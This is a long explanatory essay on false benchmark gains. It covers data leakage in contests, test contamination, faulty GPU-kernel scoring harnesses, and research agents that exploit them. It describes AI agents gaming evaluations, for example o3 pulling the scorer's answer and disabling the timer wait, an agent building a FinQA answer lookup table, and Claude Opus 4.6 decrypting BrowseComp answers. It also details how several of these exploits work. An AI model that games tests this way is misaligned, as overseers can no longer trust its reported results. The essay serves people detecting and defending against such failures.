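Entrants in the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest, had to find breast cancer in X-ray images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Rosset and colleagues, whose team won, noticed that the patients' identification numbers predicted the disease.

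| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

Within the highest range, patient numbers separated patients with cancer from healthy ones even more clearly than the table shows. All 18 patients with cancer in that range had numbers below 4,870,000, along with only three healthy patients. The pattern held in the test data, and the team gave its model the number range as an extra input.

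The winners guessed that the ranges came from different hospitals, such as a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined cases from different periods to include more patients with cancer. Rosset and colleagues point out that a patient number might be a legitimate input if it reflected, say, a region where cancer was more common. It would not be if patients were in a particular group *because* they had cancer, as seems to have happened here.

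The winning entry's final score was 0.0933 out of a possible 0.1, and the runner-up's was 0.089. Anyone who saw only those scores would have assumed that one good team had slightly outperformed another.

In the INFORMS contest of the same year, contestants had to identify patients with pneumonia from hospital records. The organisers deleted the diagnosis codes for pneumonia but left the other codes. A patient whose only diagnosis was pneumonia therefore had no codes, although another field still marked the record as medical. In the test data, every patient with that combination had pneumonia.

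Rosset and colleagues, who won this contest too, describe how a small change to a model exploited the leak. One version of their model treated the number of diagnosis codes as a numeric variable, so it could learn only that the risk rose or fell steadily with that number, and its AUC was 0.80. When they treated each number of codes as a separate category, the model could give "no codes" its own weight, and the AUC rose to 0.88. They write that such a large improvement from such a small change should have raised concerns.

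They had already found the leak by examining the data, and their analysis suggested that it could produce an AUC of 0.84 by itself. They also had a program that automatically built new features by combining information from the hospital's tables. With those features, the model reached 0.88 even without the leak as an input, and they concluded that the program had probably captured the leak on its own. An automated search can therefore exploit a leak that neither the agent nor its overseer knows about, and the agent's notes would contain no evidence of bad intent.

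Other contests had different leaks. Rosset and colleagues report that the organisers of the KDD Cup 2000 accidentally left traces of their own testing in the data, which significantly helped the contestants who spotted them. Ron Kohavi was one of the organisers. In the KDD Cup 2007, the data for one task revealed some of the answers to another.

Leaked information can also come from outside the contest. In a 2011 Kaggle challenge, contestants had to predict which connections between anonymous users of a social network were real. Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the leakage survey, won with Elaine Shi and Benjamin Rubinstein. They recognised the network as part of the photo-sharing site Flickr, collected their own copy of its public connections and matched many of the anonymous users to real accounts. They could then look up the answers for those users, even though the names had been removed.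 Scores on the test set could not show whether an answer had been predicted or looked up. *Leakage in data mining* cites the controversy over this contest as evidence that leakage was still a serious problem.

### Stating a reasonable score in advance

Rosset and colleagues recommend that researchers form an idea of what a reasonable model should achieve and investigate any model that does much better or much worse. It is best to write down the expectation before the experiment, because people who have already seen an AUC of 0.94 can easily persuade themselves that they expected it.

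The rule works when researchers have a basis for the expectation. For premature births, the scores of single features gave a rough idea of what was possible, and the published results were far above it. For photograph quality, researchers could compare a new result with years of small improvements. With a completely new dataset, they may have nothing comparable, and an agent that invents an expected figure gains little from writing it down.

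Even a good estimate of the expected result has a margin of error, and a leak can go unnoticed if the inflated result still falls within it. Someone who expected a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 for age would have accepted both the sound result of 0.80 and the leaky one of 0.83. A narrower range would catch more leaks, but it would also flag many real improvements for inspection.

When nobody knows what score is reasonable, Rosset and colleagues suggest comparing several models on the same task and investigating large differences. This suits a research agent, which makes such a comparison on every turn. In the INFORMS contest, an overseer might not have known whether a score of 0.88 was too high for predicting pneumonia, but could more easily have seen that treating one variable differently should not have added 0.08.

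Analysts can make the same comparison for individual inputs. *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future*, by the data-science consultancy Elder Research, advises analysts to look hardest at any input that works too well. The firm's consultants were trying to predict which members of a car club would buy an insurance product. They found a code in about a quarter of the records, and every member with that code had bought the insurance. After a long inquiry, they learned that the code recorded how a customer had cancelled the policy, so only members who had already bought the insurance could have it.

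## Test questions the model has already seen

An agent can write a correct program and still report a false gain, because the language model inside the program may have been trained on the test answers or may look them up. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a likely case when their research agent beat the published record on APPS, a set of programming problems. The agent had built its solution on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model whose training data probably included APPS or similar problems. Checking every line of the agent's code would not reveal a leak, because any leak happened when another company trained the coding model.

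Contamination is harder to trace than a leak in the agent's own pipeline, because an overseer can inspect the pipeline but developers rarely publish a language model's training data.

### How the answers reach a model

The simplest case is an exact copy of the test in the training data, which developers collect from across the web. A paraphrase or translation can teach a model the answer just as well, and a developer who deletes only exact copies will miss it. Published solutions, such as a forum post or a contest winner's code, can also reveal the answer without quoting the question. A model with a search tool can find the answers during the test, even if its training data contained none of them.

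Practice on similar questions can also raise a model's score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term *task contamination* for cases where a model has seen a benchmark's training examples but not its test questions. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may only need to continue a familiar pattern. This matters if the developer claims that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems, but much less if the claim is only that it can do school mathematics.

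The effect on a score is simple to calculate:

*rise in score = share of questions contaminated × rise in accuracy on those questions*

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions it hasn't seen and 95% of questions it has. Its score rises by about 1 point if it has seen 3% of the test, and by 17.5 points if it has seen half.

Most of this effect cancels out if the baseline uses the same contaminated model. A false gain appears when a change gives the new system better access to the answers than the baseline had. An agent might switch to a model that has seen the test, or turn on web search. It might also train the model in a way that brings out answers the model had already memorised, which is one explanation for a strange result from 2025.

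### A 21-point gain from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each practice question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The program normally rewards correct answers, but in one version of the experiment it rewarded answers at random, each with a probability of one half.

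Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. The same spurious rewards mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

The random-reward run suggests that only about 8 of the 29.1 points gained depended on the rewards being correct. A researcher who had tested only correct rewards would probably have attributed the whole gain to them.

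Random rewards can change a model systematically because of a safety limit in the training algorithm called clipping. It stops an update from raising a token's probability too far, for example to more than 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach only 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, so it never applies, because a probability cannot exceed 1. On this account, training strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write. The disagreement is mainly about whether the strengthened output was memorised answers or a useful way of working.

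**Existing skills.** Shao and colleagues favoured the second explanation. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 included Python code, although the model had no way to run it. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share containing code to about 95%. The researchers also raised the score to 64.4% without any training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

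*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised problems by giving them the first 60% of each one and checking whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often they succeeded. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
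| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model probably couldn't do this by reasoning, since the missing part often contains the question. Qwen's success rate fell to zero on the two tests from 2025, which came out after the model. A test's age doesn't reliably show whether a model has seen it, though, because Qwen could complete almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

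Chandak and colleagues include *Spurious Rewards* among the papers with understated baselines. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored much lower with the standard chat format, which wraps a question in markers for the user's and model's turns. They attribute much of the apparent gain to the model learning to handle this format.

### What new problems showed

If the gain came from memorised answers, it should disappear on unpublished problems. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Because the correct answers had many decimal places, close answers earned partial credit.

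The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically or not at all, and the small improvements faded as the problems got longer. Performance collapsed when the program reversed the rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the MATH-500 gain. Their result is good evidence against a general improvement in mathematics, but their new test also used a different kind of problem. Long decimal arithmetic is unlike a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025 the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the contamination explanation, although each AIME set has only 30 questions.

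Later studies suggest that contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model. They also argue that clipping alone cannot teach a model anything useful.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on computer-generated mathematics problems. It compared a version from the end of the model's main training with one trained on another 5 billion tokens, including more task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When those answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7.

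In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the practice questions with random tokens, which contained no mathematics to learn. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but it never exceeded 23% without that instruction. The instruction apparently prompted the model to work in a way that training could strengthen.

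The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and most runs with random rewards gain far less. In one condition of the first experiment, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The task-focused text may also have included many problems similar to the test questions. If so, task contamination could explain part of the effect, even though the test questions were new.

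The explanations are compatible. Qwen had clearly memorised much of MATH-500, and random rewards can clearly bring out skills in other models. How much each contributed to the 21.4 points is still unknown. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the model's internal workings, supports the memorisation explanation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) treat the question as open in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward programs. Shao and colleagues write in their revised summary from February 2026 that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

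### Finding the answers during a test

A model with a search tool can be contaminated after training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, examined three Perplexity search agents. The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if one of the pages was a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets.

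| Test | Questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions) | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (4,326 factual questions) | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, each question asked four times) | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one case, an agent worked out its own answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, then found the official answer and used that instead. One agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions from this test than on the others, and another's was 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

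Even if having seen a question raises accuracy on it by 15 percentage points, contamination of 3.4% of the questions would raise the total score by only about half a point. Nobody would notice that by looking for implausible gains. It could still change a ranking, since two leading models differed by only 2.2 points on this test.

Search itself had a much larger effect, roughly tripling the score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of that increase remained when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, but it may not all have been legitimate, because papers and blogs also reproduce test questions. When the researchers excluded pages published after the test, the score fell noticeably but stayed well above the score without search. An overseer who saw the tripled score would have been right to check the sources without dismissing the whole gain.

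The rates apply to particular search tools. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its previews. Han and colleagues also counted only complete copies of the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses three levels of contamination: pages with information about the benchmark, pages that contain the question but not its answer, and pages that contain both. A page with only the question may still include context that narrows the search.

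### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its creators published the answers only in encrypted form, but Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had still gained access to them.

When several copies of Claude worked together on BrowseComp, Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude had answered with material from the benchmark. According to a summary of Anthropic's account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, most of this material came from ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that quoted the answers. In two cases, Claude suspected that it was taking a test and worked out which one.

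The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes one of the two cases. Claude went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified the test as BrowseComp and found the decryption method and password in the benchmark's public code. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so Claude found another copy on Hugging Face and wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers.

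The effect on the score was tiny. In its corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic explains that an improved detection program flagged the 11 answers. Anthropic then blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. Claude still answered eight of them correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single copy of Claude, the improved program flagged three answers that the original had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

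The model gave contaminated answers on 0.87% of questions (11 cases) when working in a group and on 0.24% (3 cases) when working alone. A group probably searches more and has more chances to find a leak, but with so few cases, the difference could also be chance.

Token use was a better warning than the score. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one attempt used 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. An overseer could look for such outliers in the traces, although an agent that finds the answer in a blog post may use fewer tokens than usual.

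Testing can also create new leaks. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post about Anthropic's findings, points out that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. An agent's searches may therefore leave clues that another agent finds in a later test.

### How to detect contamination

A developer who has the training data can search it for *overlap*, meaning long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the data. The search finds exact copies easily, but it misses paraphrases and translations, and it can flag harmless text, such as a famous passage that a test question quotes.

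Some test creators add a *marker string*, often called a canary string, to their files, a random sequence of characters that would not otherwise occur on the web. Before training, developers can delete any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly seen one of the files. The method fails if someone copies a question without the string. It also does little to stop an agent with a search tool. Claude located BrowseComp's marker string while finding the answers.

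Outsiders can test the model itself, as Wu and colleagues did with their incomplete problems. Other probes hide an answer option and ask the model to guess it, or measure whether the model assigns unusually high probability to even the least predictable words of a test question. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes such probes as noisy and contested. A positive result can be convincing, as it was for MATH-500, but a negative one is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because it may have memorized an answer without being able to recite the question.

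Another method is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. For GSM1k, people wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, an older, widely published set. If a model does much better on the old problems than on equally hard new ones, it has probably seen the old ones or close copies. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

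This approach measures the effect on the score directly and doesn't require the training data, but it can't detect small effects. If a model gets about 80% right on two tests of 1,000 questions each, the difference between its scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points from chance alone. The difference would have to exceed about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss contamination that adds 2 points. The new questions may also be slightly harder than the old ones, which would look like contamination. And a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems will do well on both tests.

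Changing the numbers in old questions is an easier alternative. It detects memorised answers, but not a memorised method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in common test questions, but it stopped using Python when they rewrote the story around the numbers. Testing only one kind of variation can therefore mislead researchers about what a model has learned.

### Old Kaggle contests as tests for research agents

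Contamination is especially hard to rule out when the test is a past contest. MLE-bench, a widely used benchmark for research agents, consists of 75 old Kaggle contests, many of whose winners published their code and explained their methods. The share of contests in which the best agent would have won a medal rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. Some of that increase may come from better recall of winning solutions.

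Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of their agent's improvement came from reasoning and how much from retrieving solutions in its training data. The agent kept improving over 72 hours, which suggested that it wasn't overfitting. This doesn't rule out retrieval, because more attempts also give a model more chances to retrieve a winning method. Hiding the test labels, as they did, doesn't rule it out either.

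A solution that an agent remembers can still be a real improvement. If it predicts new data well, the score is correct, and a company that wants a good model may not care where the idea came from. Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention the argument that agents should use everything already published and try to improve on it. But the score doesn't show that the agent could do equally well on a problem nobody has solved.

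The group also tested its agent on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, and the agent beat the published record on 11. When the researchers read the code, they found problems with five of the 11 results. On FinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0, against the published record of 0.78. On another task, it had trained on data that served as the test set.

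The size of the improvement would not have distinguished the sound results from the bad ones. The FinQA score was 28% above the record, while the largest improvement with no detected problem, on predicting a property of molecules, reduced the error by 29%. The perfect score and the type of task were better clues. The sound results came mostly from tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, which left little opportunity for an existing model to supply the answers.

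Some newer agents also store *insights*, which are written advice drawn from earlier tasks or published solutions, and use them on later tasks. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these stores may contain solutions to the contest an agent is about to attempt. Developers often don't report whether they removed them. Removing a contest by name isn't enough, because later contests may build on it. For example, a gold-medal entry in Kaggle's second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest reused code from the winner of the first. Such concerns were one reason the MLE-bench leaderboard stopped accepting new entries.

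Jin and colleagues built a stricter test from 160 contests. They held out 12 as targets and drew insights only from the other 148, after excluding any contest that a target could have influenced. The insights still raised the agent's normalised score by 123.9% on average, and all 12 tasks improved. An overseer who knew how easily insights can leak might well have rejected a gain that large, even though the test had ruled out the obvious leak.

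The language model's training data may still have included solutions to the 12 targets. But the agent without insights used the same model, so memorised solutions should have raised its score too. Memorisation could explain the difference in scores only if the insights also helped the model recall those solutions.

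## Faulty scoring code and agents that exploit it

A gain can be false even when the data are clean and the model has never seen the test set, because the harness may compute the wrong score. Many of the best-documented cases involve GPU kernels. A kernel harness has to check that a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes, and it can get either one wrong.

### Faults that need no cheating

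Timing errors are common because a GPU works separately from the main program, which hands over a calculation and moves on without waiting for the result. If the harness stops its timer at that moment, it measures only the handover, and a slow kernel can appear almost instantaneous.

Very short calculations are also hard to time. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench problems took microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The lab enlarged the problems, which raised the running time of one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

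The correctness check can pass a kernel that computes nothing. Suppose the harness runs a trusted reference program, which writes the right answer into a block of memory, and then frees that block. The new kernel may get the same block for its output. If it writes nothing there, the harness finds the old answer and marks the kernel correct.

A harness also has to accept small differences, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. This tolerance is too loose if the outputs are tiny. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the harness accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. METR removed 43 KernelBench tasks in early 2025, some of them because their outputs were about this small. Other tasks had the same correct output for every input, so a kernel could return it without reading the input.

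When language models are scored incorrectly, the fault is often in the code that reads their answers. Such faults may have lowered some of the baselines in the reinforcement-learning papers. Programming tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, developers of open-source projects often write tests to validate one specific change.

### Reflection 70B

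A bug of this kind partly explained a much-publicised claim in September 2024. Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced that Reflection 70B, his modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was the world's best open-source model. According to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*, some researchers distrusted the scores immediately. Two days after the announcement, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model seemed to perform worse than the original Llama.

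Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem a month later. He had found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external service, and he said it had inflated scores on tests such as MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) quotes from the post-mortem and gives the revised scores.

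| Test | Announced score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |

The GSM8K score was the easiest to doubt because it allowed for only about ten wrong answers in 1,319 questions, including any caused by mistakes in the answer key. The bug affected the MATH score more, but the resulting 79.7% looked less remarkable.

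The bug explains only part of the episode, because the revised scores are still too high to account for the poor results that outsiders obtained. The revised scores also come from Chaudhary, who has an interest in the outcome, and a critic pointed out that he could have used the intervening month to train a new model.

### Why a search finds the faults

An automated search can exploit a fault in the harness without any intent to deceive, because it tries many kernels and keeps the fastest. An engineer who writes one kernel may never trigger the fault, but the search needs to trigger it only once. Suppose one candidate in 500 accidentally causes a timing error that makes it appear 50 times as fast as the baseline, while no sound candidate is more than twice as fast. In a search through 1,000 candidates, there is about an 86% chance that at least one causes the error, in which case the search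 will select a faulty candidate.

Luck also produces false gains in a long search, but ordinary seed noise limits their size. A broken timer has no such limit.

Many systems then build on the highest-scoring result. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows its language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asks for a better one. If the fastest kernel is fast because of a fault in the harness, the system gives the models that kernel as the best example to learn from. The system also retrieves successful kernels from related tasks, so one exploit could spread to other tasks.

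### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese startup Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system takes operations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and rewrites them as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The company claimed that the new kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

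The system produced about 30,000 kernels for KernelBench's 250 tasks and matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them. The median speedup was 1.52 times, but a few speedups were 50 times or more.

Some large speedups have a simple explanation. Sakana reported that one kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix about 57 times as fast as PyTorch. That gain may well have been real. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, so a specialised kernel only has to rescale each row of the other matrix, whereas a general routine does the full multiplication.

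Other results were false, including a claimed speedup of 150 times for one kernel. A Twitter user called main_horse tested the kernel and found that it was about three times slower than PyTorch. It had passed the correctness check because reused memory still held the right answer from an earlier calculation.

Sakana had missed at least two warnings. It had benchmarked the kernel twice and got very different results, but it published without resolving the difference. Halfacree also reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from a previous PyTorch run. The staff therefore knew about this type of exploit and had checked their top kernels, but they still missed one.

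By 24 February, Sakana had apologised and said that it had made the harness more robust and was revising the paper. It said the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and could find other exploits too. The corrected report says "a small percentage of cases" and still gives a median speedup of 1.52 times, which a few false results would hardly affect, however extreme they were.

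False speedups can raise an average substantially. Later that year, the company's researchers ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The paper also gives examples of false speedups of 50 to 120 times that passed KernelBench's checks. If the 3.13 is a simple average, about four false speedups of 80 times would explain the difference, though some of the excluded tasks may also have had real gains.

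Outsiders using Sakana's published kernels had to allow for more exploits. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest until one passed.

### Common exploits in KernelBench

Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four common exploits in KernelBench v0.1. Two depend on the harness faults described above. Some kernels compute nothing and leave the reference answer in memory, and others run their work where the timer doesn't measure it. In the other two, the model avoids the task, either by calling an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel or by writing a kernel and never using it.

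The lab strongly recommends that researchers inspect any output with a high score, even after running every automated check, because new exploits appear when it blocks the old ones. Inspecting high scores works best for the first two exploits, which can produce implausibly short times. If a model's code calls PyTorch's own routine, it will usually run at about PyTorch's speed, so someone looking for extreme results would not notice it.

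### Two cases from 2026

In January 2026, an implausibly large speedup exposed a faulty kernel that had passed every automated check. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the startup's agent wrote the kernel for an AMD chip, and it appeared to be 104.9 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the chip allows, because the agent had added two small working arrays to a large one that already filled the available space. The version of AMD's software in use did not report the problem, and the kernel returned meaningless numbers after 0.020 milliseconds.

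These numbers passed because the tolerance was too loose. The correct output was 16,384 probabilities that add up to 1, so a typical value was about 0.00006, but the harness accepted errors of up to 0.001.

Wafer's staff investigated because "the number looked wrong". AMD's published peak for the chip is about 163 trillion operations per second, and the result would have required roughly 20 times that speed. Wafer says 1,000 times, which seems to be a mistake. The staff reran their existing checks by hand, and the kernel still passed. It crashed only on a newer version of AMD's software. They then added a check that runs each kernel several times on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ at all.

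Wafer calls this reward hacking, but it looks more like an accident. The arrays had an ordinary purpose in the calculation, and an engineer could easily have made the same mistake.

The second case shows why a fixed limit on believable speedups can fail. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) got speedups of more than 1,000 times in early runs on one kernel. The harness timed each kernel repeatedly on inputs at the same memory addresses, so the agent added a cache that returned the first run's output when the addresses matched. After the researchers banned such caches, the final kernel was 92.7 times as fast as the PyTorch reference.

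On another kernel, however, they reported a 1,101-fold speedup as a sound result. This kernel selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens from a text. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, as in 69 of the 128 test cases, the kernel can select all of them without calculating any scores. The PyTorch reference does the full calculation anyway. An existing optimised library was 52 times as fast as the reference, so the new kernel was about 21 times as fast as the library.

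That is still a large gain, and no human reviewed the kernel's code. But its output had to match the reference exactly, and the shortcut is mathematically valid. An overseer who rejected every speedup above 1,000 times would have been right to reject the first kernel but probably wrong to reject the second.

Luo and colleagues also saw their agents make the opposite mistake. When an unrelated bug made a test fail, the agents sometimes attributed the failure to their latest optimisation and removed it, even though it was useful.

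### High scores on RE-Bench

METR has the most direct evidence on how many exploits a search for high scores will find. Its RE-Bench benchmark has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training script run faster. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 attempted the tasks.

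When METR asked o3 to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU. The kernel therefore seemed correct and almost infinitely fast.

METR's reviewers first looked at runs with anomalously high scores and found exploits in three groups of tasks. They then read every o3 run on those tasks and found far more attempts to cheat, many of which had failed and so had not produced high scores.

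An agent's failed attempt to exploit the scoring code doesn't create a false gain, so missing it does no immediate harm to the results. But the attempt is a reason to distrust the agent's next high score, and an overseer who reads only the best runs won't know about it.

METR could not detect exploits by looking for unusually high scores on HCAST, its collection of software tasks. Many of the tasks are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1, so an exploit scores no higher than an honest success. METR instead had another language model read the runs and flag suspicious ones for human review. This process found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs, though it may have missed some. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

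An overseer should be much more suspicious at such rates. In the earlier worked example, if the initial error rate were 30% instead of 5%, the chance that a 3-point gain came from an error would rise from 31% to 79%. The 79% somewhat overstates the risk on RE-Bench, since the 30% includes exploits that failed. On one task, though, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run, so even a modest improvement there needed checking.

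METR also compared its two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two exploits. The language-model monitor alone found two more, and the high-score method alone found one more.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many exploits both methods missed. The monitor caught two of the three exploits that the high-score method found. If it caught two-thirds of all exploits, the four it found imply a total of six, one more than METR had found. The real number could easily be higher, because the sample is tiny and blatant exploits are easier for both methods to detect. Both methods also flagged many runs without exploits, so METR used them only to choose which runs people should read.

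Some extreme scores on RE-Bench were real. On the kernel task, the older models o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat all nine human experts. The experts seldom cheated, even though METR paid them more for higher scores. METR knows of only one who used an exploit like the models'. A surprising score from o3 therefore deserved more suspicion than the same score from a human expert.

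Telling o3 not to cheat did little to change its behaviour in METR's tests, where it still used exploits in most runs. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, asked o3 to speed up a training script without changing the resulting model. o3 could get a very fast time by copying the finished model and skipping the training. A language-model judge found exploits in all ten runs. Telling o3 not to copy the model made no difference, but after a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, only three of ten runs contained an exploit. This suggests that the wording of an instruction matters, although ten runs are too few to show by how much.

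### Exploits by later models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models released after o3 in eight settings, some of which did not involve coding. Every frontier model in the study used exploits, and Grok 4 had some of the highest rates.

A faulty harness can also encourage exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025) found exploits much more often on programming problems whose tests were arbitrary or contradicted the instructions. For example, a problem might ask for positive integers while its test expects an answer that includes 0. A program that follows the instructions fails the test, so an agent can get full marks only by hard-coding the expected answers or changing the test.

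*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, reports that agents hid work from the timer, reused stored results during the timed runs and replaced the timing functions.

*SOL-ExecBench* describes a kernel that produced the right answer during a setup pass but did no work in the timed repetitions, so they took almost no time. The agent had failed to pass a setting from one part of the code to another. The paper calls this a sophisticated exploit, but it could also have been an ordinary programming mistake.

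Another exploit was to calculate with lower precision than the problem required. This may make a kernel only a few times as fast, so the result can look like a good optimisation. *SOL-ExecBench* audits any runtime below the hardware limit, but a kernel that uses this exploit may still have a runtime well above that limit. Reviewers have to catch it by tightening the tolerance or reading the code.

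*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the baseline, added hidden tests, and then used two language models to review all 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, however small the speedup.

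## What AI research agents do with results that look too good

In most of the kernel cases, people found the false speedup after the agent had finished. An agent sees its scores before anyone else does, so it could stop and look for a mistake. Researchers have tested whether agents do this by giving them tasks with a built-in trap or by reading the complete traces of their work. The agents often accepted the suspicious result and sometimes preferred it, although clear rules and tighter control of the test data helped.

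### Scores above a known ceiling

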